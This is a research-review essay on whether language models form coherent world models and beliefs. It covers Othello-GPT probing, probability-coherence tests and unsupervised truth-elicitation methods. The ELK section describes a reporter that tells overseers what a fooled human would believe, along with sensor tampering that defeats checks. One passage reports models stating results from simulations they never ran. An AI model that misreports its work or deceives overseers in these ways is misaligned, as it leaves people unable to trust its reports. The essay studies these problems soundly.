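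*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a similar network can learn a Newtonian model when researchers build in a few general assumptions, such as that nearby positions should have similar representations and that recent positions matter most. How much of the past the network could use determined which kind of model it learned. A network can learn a coherent law from position data alone, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has learned one.

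### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs to turn them their own color. A disc may change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

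Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Their best nonlinear probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe on a network with random weights. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player to move, instead of black or white.

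In their most important experiment, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different color for one disc, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. Before the edit, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors per position against the edited board, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been repeating games from its training data.

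This is close to the definition of a world model used here, because changing one representation changes every prediction that depends on it. Othello-GPT also passes the 2024 test. It scores 0.98 for treating histories that lead to the same board alike, and its scores for telling boards apart are nearly perfect. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with similar internal features.

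Some researchers reply that the same network may be a collection of local rules. A 2024 analysis of its neurons found one that applies the rule "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule doesn't apply to similar positions elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct the result. Other neurons recognize patterns that make one particular move legal. The researchers could not rule out a single general procedure operating alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there is none.

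The editing experiment was about how the network uses its record of the board, while the objection is about how the network produces that record. Even if many clumsy rules update the record, the predictions will fit one position as long as they all use it. But such rules may fail in unusual positions, and they may not provide what a new task needs.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of the second problem. They fine-tuned Othello networks to report the whole board. Even when the reported board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the networks seemed to recover only as much of the board as was needed to choose a legal move.

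In another test, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a few examples. A transformer that had already learned Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same board the same label (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at separating different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Random labels make this a strange test, because a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar boards the same label, which counts as an error.

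The choice of training games also affects the results. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games. A probe could read the board from this network with an error of 9.4%, but the network scored 0.00 on a test of whether it treated different histories leading to the same board alike. When Vafa and colleagues (2024) replaced 10% of its moves with other legal ones, only 5% of its games were valid throughout. Experts avoid many legal moves, so their games give a network less information about which moves the rules allow.

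### Space and simulated worlds in language models

Othello-GPT learned one small world from millions of examples, whereas a language model has to represent a new situation from a short description. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. In a simplified three-dimensional view of the activations, "above" and "below" pointed in opposite directions, and "above and right" lay within about 7° of the sum of "above" and "right". Adding one of these directions to the activations could also change the relation the model gave in its answer.

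The geometry was much less tidy before the simplification, with an angle of about 67° between the combined relation and the sum. The sentences also contained the words "above" and "right", so the probes may have detected those words rather than a layout of objects.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it tests relations that the prompt didn't state. The researchers told models that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. In a second prompt, Daisy, Eve and Fiona had the same relationships. The researchers then replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve and asked about the mixed family.

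The model answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, and it still identified Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If it had attached "daughter of Daisy" to Eve's name, it should have answered that Eve's mother was Daisy. Eve had instead taken Beth's place in the whole family, which suggests that the model represents the family's structure separately from the names. The results were similar for other relations and for all the models that could do the basic task. The researchers could also implant false relationships by altering a small part of the models' memory of the prompt, and this changed the answers in predictable ways.

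However, Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored relationships as separate links between pairs and combined them only when a question required it, rather than placing everyone in one overall system of coordinates. Separate links can put A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, and the conflict appears only when the model combines all three. This circle could not arise if the model gave each object a position on a line. In the example family, the two stated relationships could not conflict, so separate links were enough for coherent answers.

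The representations may be even more divided when the tasks differ. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that changing spatial representations in the middle layers of language models changes their answers, which suggests that the models use these representations. But they fade in later layers, and those for relations, orientation and coordinates overlap little. This supports the view that a model holds many partial pictures.

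Language models can also simulate environments described in text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict what happens after each action in household tasks, science experiments, text adventures and an online shop. After training, Qwen2.5-7B predicted the exact result 99.9% of the time in the household tasks and 79.1% of the time in the shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only three examples, scored 77.0% and 56.7%.

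To see whether the simulated worlds stayed coherent over many steps, they let AI agents complete tasks inside them and then repeated the same actions in the real environments. In the household, the agents' success rate with these actions was 96% of what they achieved when they worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop it was only 67%. (The comparison uses overall success rates, so it doesn't show that each simulated episode matched a real one.)

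Small error rates compound over several steps. If errors were independent, a simulator that is right 79.1% of the time would get five steps in a row right only 31% of the time, though many mistakes don't affect the task. In the household, the researchers gave the model a full description of the starting state, including objects the agent could not yet see, so the model had to keep track of the world but not discover it. In the shop, the model had to invent search results without being given the shop's contents, so the results could be coherent and still wrong.

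### Accuracy, a decodable state and coherence

A model that was perfectly accurate at every step would also be coherent. Vafa and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible history, it has recovered the whole system of states and rules. In practice, researchers usually check only the model's top choice after typical histories, and they find accuracy slightly below 100%. If each turn of a taxi route is legal 99.8% of the time, a route of 100 turns has no errors only 82% of the time. A high score on single steps therefore shows that a model does well in familiar situations, but its remaining errors may imply an impossible map.

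Language models can also solve problems correctly but answer related questions inconsistently. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. They also gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further clues could be true. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time.

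A probe can read the taxi's current intersection from a network's internal state 99% of the time, even when the network often treats two routes to the same corner differently. This is possible because the probe tests only whether the network encodes the intersection. A driver also needs to know which streets lead from it. Even when the network encodes both, traces of the route taken may still influence the next turn.

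If a model's answers are coherent, at least one possible world fits them all, but that world need not be ours. In one of the 2023 repairs, the language model had correctly answered that river deltas do not always provide fresh water. But it had also answered that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct answer. Coherent answers also don't show whether the coherence comes from the network or from a solver outside it.

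The experiments with edited representations give more evidence about coupling because they test a state and the coherence of the predictions together. After researchers changed the color of one disc inside Othello-GPT, nearly all of the predicted moves fitted the new board. After Eve replaced Beth, the answers about her mother, her daughter and her mother's granddaughter all fitted the new family. A similar experiment on the Manhattan networks would change the represented intersection and check whether the whole route after it was possible from there.

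## How much coherence a belief requires, and how much current models show

After Eve took Beth's place in the family, the model's answers all changed together. Few other results are that consistent, but people aren't that consistent either, and we readily say that they have beliefs. At some point, a system's answers conflict so much that it no longer makes sense to attribute a belief to it. Where we put that point has practical consequences. For example, researchers who test models for lying have to assume that a model can believe one thing while it says another.

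### Beliefs as predictions of behavior

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system believes whatever an observer must attribute to it to make sense of its behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes a version that Goldstein and Lederman wrote for language models in 2025. On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them.

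The words "sufficiently well" leave room for mistakes. If 18 of someone's 20 answers fit the belief that there is one bird, we can attribute that belief and treat the other two answers as slips. But for Davidson, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, states that don't largely fit together would not be beliefs at all. David Lewis's interpreter is more forgiving, and attributes the errors we would have made ourselves with the same evidence and training.

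We can apply this standard to the bird example by checking how well each possible belief predicts the model's four answers.

| Belief we attribute | "How many birds?" 1 | "Are there 2 birds?" yes | "Is there 1 bird?" no | "Are there any birds?" no | Answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No birds | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 of 4 |
| One bird | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 of 4 |
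| Two birds | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Three birds | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1 of 4 |

The model's correct answer of "1" suggests that it believes there is one bird, but that belief predicts none of its other answers. The best hypotheses about what it believes each predict two answers, and with several hypotheses to choose from, one would usually fit that well by luck. So by this standard the model has no belief about the number of birds, unless further questions reveal a pattern.

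### Beliefs as internal states

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior is enough to identify a language model's beliefs. We can test what a person believes by offering a bet, but a language model can't collect winnings, and money may not motivate it. Researchers can, however, read and alter a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain activity. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and they propose four conditions for calling it belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

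| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | The state obeys logic or probability, survives rewording, and extends to combinations with words like "and" |
| Uniformity | Researchers can decode the state in the same way for different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output |

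Accuracy isn't enough to make a state a belief about our world, because on any list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online, so the state could be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what is true in one particular novel could be perfectly coherent.

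Researchers can test for use by changing the state and looking at what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending the newspaper.

The counting module in the bird model meets some of these conditions. Its output for a clear photograph is coherent, since it doesn't represent one bird and two birds at once, and it works the same way for birds and bananas. But it didn't always count well, and it represents only a number, which the model could use to answer "How many birds?" but could hardly use to answer "Are there 2 birds?"

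So the interpretationist finds no belief about the birds, while Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions identify something that plays part of a belief's role. This difference affects how we explain contradictions. A model that contradicts itself may have a count but fail to use it, or it may have no count, and we can't tell which from behavior alone. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine internal representations and dispositions to act separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

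### What people get wrong

Neither standard can require perfect coherence, because then people would fail it. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who fit the stereotype of a feminist. People consistently thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

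Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) discuss a more recent case in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. Shortly before the 2020 US election, 1,451 Americans judged how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states and combinations of states. The probabilities they gave for each candidate winning the same state often did not add up to 100%, even though both questions were in the same block.

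One explanation is that people have coherent probabilities but report them with random errors, which are larger for complicated events. This resembles weak coupling because the errors arise between the belief and the answer. Another explanation is that thinking about one event changes a person's state of mind before they judge the next, so there may be no single set of probabilities behind the answers.

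Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the election questions as 553 of the participants. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. But it sometimes rated a combination of two events as more probable than one of them, as people did with Linda. Unlike the human participants, it never rated a combination as more probable than both. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* had also found human-like errors in earlier models.

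### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder based an experiment on the interpretationist standard. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to find the werewolves among them, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment, and the unknown was which of two groups had the higher average result.

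For each case, a model responded to 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under stated conditions, which took three forms:

- Act if the probability of the event is at least some threshold.
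- Act on the assumption that missing a real case costs r times as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins r points if the event is real and loses 1 point if it isn't.

The bet is worth zr − (1 − z) points on average, where z is the probability of the event. This is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1), so a bet at r = 4 should lead to the same choice as a threshold of 20%. The same holds for the costs. Smolin and Wilder used four values of r, which correspond to thresholds from 5% to 33.3%.

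They then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they call a latent belief. For a decision, the formula is

logit Pr(action) = α + β · logit(z).

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The value of z belongs to the case, and α and β belong to the prompt. Together, α and β set the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not. β also determines how sharply the model's behavior changes around the threshold. For a prompt with a threshold of 20%, the formula gives these chances of acting:

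| Latent belief z | Chance of acting if β = 1 | Chance of acting if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |

Smolin and Wilder allow only positive values of β, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. Without some restriction like this, the test would be too easy to pass, because a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of behavior in one number.

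They estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in responses that the predictions account for.

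For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. Both were much lower for weak models, whose decisions followed z only loosely. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of decision and tested it on the third, and fitted it to two domains and tested it on the other. It still predicted the strongest models' behavior, with concordance close to 1 and R² of about 0.6 to 0.8.

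Adding a second latent number hardly improved the predictions for any of the nine models. If a model had used one representation of a patient to estimate probabilities and another to place bets, the second number should have helped. The result is evidence against fragmentation, at least between estimating and deciding.

For the best models, the answer to one question, which asked for a numerical probability, had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Researchers can therefore measure these latent beliefs fairly well just by asking. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models' decisions contained information about the truth that was missing from the latent belief z. They found very little for the most capable models.

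### Whether the belief belongs to the model

A language model's weights stay the same between conversations, but its input text changes. To find out how much a belief depends on that text, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. After each piece, they asked for a probability five times, in separate continuations.

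About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The rest was variation between answers that followed the same piece. So if a model reasons about a Werewolf player twice, it may settle on rather different suspicions and then report each of them fairly consistently. (Half of the variation may still be little in absolute terms, if all the answers about a case are close together.)

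In a second experiment, the researchers gave all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decisions usually predicted them better than probabilities that followed different reasoning about the same case, but the latter still had some predictive value. Part of what we would call the model's belief therefore holds across conversations, while the rest exists only within one.

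A model that contradicts itself between conversations may still be coherent within each one. For example, it might conclude in one conversation that there is one bird and in another that there are two. We could then attribute a belief to each conversation but no settled belief to the model. The two models in this experiment were not among the strongest, so we don't know whether more capable models' conclusions also vary this much between conversations.

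### Beliefs about different events

All 16 prompts for a case ask about the same event, so good predictions show that a model is coherent across different ways of asking. An implication, however, links two different propositions. Suppose we ran the 16 prompts on "There is exactly one bird" and again on "There are exactly two birds", and found a latent belief of 90% each time. Each estimate could perfectly predict the 16 responses for its claim, but the two claims can't both be 90% likely. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the general point that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully consistent with the rules of probability.

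In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested those rules directly on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For a pair of sentences, the labels are that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Li, He and Li asked separately whether a given label was right and whether it was not right, and the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

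The table compares Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model run with its reasoning mode turned off. For Qwen, Li and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer, and also asked it to state a probability.

| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 100% | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
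| Average direction | 5.4 points too high | 26.4 points too low | 5.4 points too high |
| "Yes" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Sum for the three labels | 114% | 71% | 103% |

The two columns for Qwen come from the same weights and the same questions, but their errors go in opposite directions. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout, as weak coupling predicts. But even the better readout was 12 points off on average. Jev's label probabilities also correlated at 0.87 with Qwen's first-word probabilities, but the sizes of their errors on the same pairs correlated at only 0.18. If the incoherence came mainly from difficult items, both models should have made their larger errors on the same items.

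In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a measure of incoherence that can cover any number of events at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at the odds implied by someone's stated probabilities, that loses them money whatever happens. One exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. The measure is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which equals the smallest maximum change to any one probability that would make the whole set coherent. If the profit is 0.01, we can make the set coherent without moving any probability by more than one percentage point.

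They asked 15 models about 14 overlapping ranges for a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. The average adjustment was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

Linking different events made the forecasts less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions that combined the returns of two stocks, the adjustment needed to make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts coherent grew by another 0.24 points, more than its entire original score. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. Forecasts were still less coherent on the sets with richer logical connections.

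*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports a similar weakness in estimates about populations. Adding up a model's estimates for subgroups gave better estimates than asking it about the whole population. The models contained relevant information about the subgroups but did not reliably use it for the whole, much like the model that could count colored blocks but not identify the most common color.

A stricter requirement is that a model should update its probabilities correctly when it receives new evidence. According to Bayes' theorem, its new probability for a hypothesis should follow from its earlier probability and from how likely it considers the evidence to be if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models deviate from this. The updates were nearly Bayesian when the evidence was presented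 in some ways, but when it was presented in others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

The rule of thumb often gave better results on later tasks than exact calculation from the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues infer that those probabilities describe the world badly. If so, making the model coherent would only spread its errors more evenly.

### What the rise with capability shows

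In most of these tests, more capable models are more coherent. But *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found no clear trend across models when it tested sets of statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". The paper scored only the sets where a model answered "yes" to the first two statements, and counted the model as coherent if it also answered "yes" to the third. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, so this result is weak evidence against the trend.

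More capable models may be more coherent because more of their answers draw on the same internal representation. But they are also better at working out an answer when asked. A model that reasons before it responds can derive consistent answers from the same information each time, without having stored any of them.

One of Andrews and Sarkar's examples seems to show a model doing this. The prompt listed a stock's last 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 40.00% for one range, 38.33% for the next, and 81.67% for the two combined, though the first two add up to 78.33%. These probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Apparently the model counted days in the list separately for each question, and miscounted at least once.

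If so, forecasts from different sessions agree when the model counts correctly, because it applies the same procedure to the same list. Putting the counts in the prompt did make the forecasts more coherent. But telling the model to count first and then use its judgment made them less coherent, so miscounting can't be the only problem.

Smolin and Wilder's results allow the same explanation. Their prompts told the models to give their reasoning before the answer. A strong model could read the patient's profile, estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold each of the 16 times. Its responses would then fit a single probability even if it had no belief about the patient beforehand. Reasoning can have an effect this large, since it raised GPT-5.4's consistency about people in a line from 79% to 99%.

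Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, provide the clearest evidence that models can produce coherence while answering. They invented protein classes and laboratory tests, so no model could have stored beliefs about them. They then gave models all the relevant probabilities and asked for updated probabilities after each test result. Without reasoning, none of the five models they tried updated accurately. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, usually by writing out Bayes' theorem and applying it.

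They also made a version that has no exact formula and so requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but when models couldn't run code, they reported results from simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and did as well as an ideal reasoner.

In another test, Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. They checked whether the answers to each set of related questions broke a basic rule of probability, such as that a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every model and rule. When they asked all the questions in a set in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the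 sets and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30 sets.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models understand the rules but have no lasting representation shared across chats. This conclusion may be too strong. Even the smallest mismatch allows a Dutch book, so a model that had stored an estimate of 60% but sometimes reported it as 59% or 61% would also break some of the rules. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts in separate sessions were incoherent too, but usually by a fraction of a percentage point. To show that the chats share no representation, we would need to know how large the violations are.

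The good results within one chat are weaker evidence of coupling than they seem, because the model can use its earlier answers to produce new ones that fit. *From Drift to Coherence* describes a related effect, in which a model's predictions drift at first and then become coherent as it keeps answering.

Reasoning at answer time can't explain the whole trend, however. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models that had only learned to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently. So at least some of the improvement is present before developers train a model to reason.

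An interpretationist doesn't need to know whether the model stored a belief or worked it out a moment ago, as long as attributing the belief predicts the model's answers. This does matter to Herrmann and Levinstein, because they want to find the state that guides the output. In a reasoning model, part of that state may be a written sentence, such as an estimate that the patient's risk is about 15%. Researchers could change the number and see whether the model's decisions change to match.

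Researchers could test how coherent the strongest models are without written reasoning by repeating the 16 prompts with reasoning turned off, in separate conversations, and adding prompts about events that imply or exclude each other. If one set of latent beliefs still predicted the answers and obeyed the rules of probability, that coherence could not have come from reasoning in writing or copying earlier answers.

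## Whether consistent answers are evidence of truthfulness

Even if one coherent set of beliefs predicted all of a model's answers, those beliefs could be false. Researchers have still tried to use consistency to find out what is true, or what a model believes, when people can't check the answers.

### The errors that a contradiction guarantees

Take N pairs of questions, with each answer belonging to only one pair, and suppose that a share c of the pairs are contradictory. Every contradictory pair contains at least one error, so the 2N answers contain at least cN errors:

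error rate ≥ cN / 2N = c/2.

There is an upper limit too if the second question in each pair is the negation of the first. A contradictory pair then contains exactly one error, and a consistent pair contains either none or two. The number of errors is at most cN + 2(1 − c)N, which gives

c/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − c/2.

In the tests by Li, He and Li, Qwen3.8-27B contradicted itself on 200 of 480 such pairs when they took the first word of its response as its answer, so between 20.8% and 79.2% of those answers were wrong. Jev contradicted itself on 32 pairs, so its error rate was between 3.3% and 96.7%. The range widens as a model becomes more consistent, and a model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate.

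The pairs must not share any answers, because one wrong answer can contradict many correct ones. If a model counts three birds in a photograph of one bird, then correctly answers ten yes/no questions about the number of birds, all ten answers might contradict the count, even though the count is the only error.

A model can answer every statement and its negation consistently and still be wrong each time, since reversing all the answers leaves the pairs just as consistent. Combined statements can expose such a reversal. Suppose a model accepts "A viper is a reptile" but rejects both "A viper is a mammal" and "A viper is a reptile and a mammal". If we reverse all three answers, the model accepts that a viper is both a reptile and a mammal while denying that it is a reptile. However, a set of false answers could also be consistent across combined statements.

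In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) concludes from Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem that if a model's probabilities allow no Dutch book, they will pass every other coherence test on the same answers. The theorem does not determine which coherent probabilities are correct.

### A reporter that describes what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get an AI system to report what it knows when we can't check its reports. The main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It has learned a great deal about what happens in the vault in order to predict what the vault's camera will show. We train a second component, the reporter, to use the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

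We can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two different reporters would answer all of those correctly. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal state represents. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

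(*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that probes trained with labels can often recover the right answer from models trained to make errors, but labels are what we lack here.)

Consistency checks seem like a way to tell the two reporters apart. The direct translator's answers should fit together because they all describe one state of the vault, while a person's guesses about different parts of a complicated scene might not. We could therefore ask many related questions and penalize the reporter for contradictions.

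A person who has been fooled but reasons well can give consistent answers that are false. For example, they might believe that the diamond is on its stand, that the thief left without it and that the owner won't find it missing. These beliefs are consistent because they all follow from the same false assumption. Penalizing contradictions might therefore just produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person.

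We could also check the answers with an experiment, such as sending someone to weigh the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that this fails if someone has also tampered with the sensors that record the result or the equipment that carries out the experiment.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful about consistency as evidence of truth. They reasoned that few features inside a language model besides truth would always take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature that does.

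For each yes/no question, they write one text that answers "yes", x+, and another that answers "no", x−. A linear probe reads the model's activations for each text and gives a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible:

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
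| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 50%, so the second term rewards it for putting one of the probabilities near zero. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activations of the "yes" texts from the activations of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting whether the last word is "yes" or "no".

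The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. As in the earlier mirror-image case, the method finds two groups of answers but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies and described how combined statements could, in principle, identify the true group.

On ten sets of questions, the contrast-consistent search probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any preference for one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. These averages leave out a sixth model, which had been trained on most of the questions. Contrast-consistent search therefore recovered information without labels, but it missed much of what the activations contained.

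Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this one case, the probe found a feature that still tracked the truth when the model's stated answers became less accurate.

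### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Take any property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and consider a probe that gives these probabilities:

| Question | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "banana" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
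| Doesn't contain "banana" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe has the lowest possible loss, but it answers "yes" to every question that contains "banana" and "no" to all the others.

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. A probe that responded only to the word would give both texts the same probability, so its loss would be high. To get a low loss, a probe has to combine the word with the final "yes" or "no", and a linear probe can do this only if the model encodes the combination linearly. But when Farquhar and colleagues added stray words or a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, the probes often did predict those instead of the right answer. The researchers conclude that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

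Levinstein and Herrmann also objected in 2023 that properties close to truth, such as being commonly believed, could satisfy the same conditions. A probe for common belief would be much like a human simulator.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix that sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. This can remove a prominent feature that divides the questions into groups, but it doesn't change the loss, so the proof still applies.

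### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement to logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of true/false labels for many examples with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

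Each probability is calculated by showing the model all the other labelled examples and having it predict the missing label. If the labels follow a concept that the model has learned, such as correct arithmetic, each one should be easy to predict from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels predictable, so the score penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem "true". The number α sets the balance between predictability and this penalty.

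They then trained the model on the labels it had produced.

| Test | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The method could outperform the supplied labels for Alpaca because those labels came from individual people, who often disagree. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

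Most of this success came from how well the labels predicted one another. On TruthfulQA, removing the penalty for contradictions made the results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, though, without the penalty the search nearly always ended with the same label for every example. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods can raise accuracy because a language model has learned which answers tend to go together. Choosing the set of answers that is most probable under the model therefore guards against arbitrary ones. On this account, the improvement depends on what the model learned from its training text, which logic alone can't supply.

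The method can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. In another test, five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. They never judged both posts more likely to be his, so their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were right.

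### Later tests of the method

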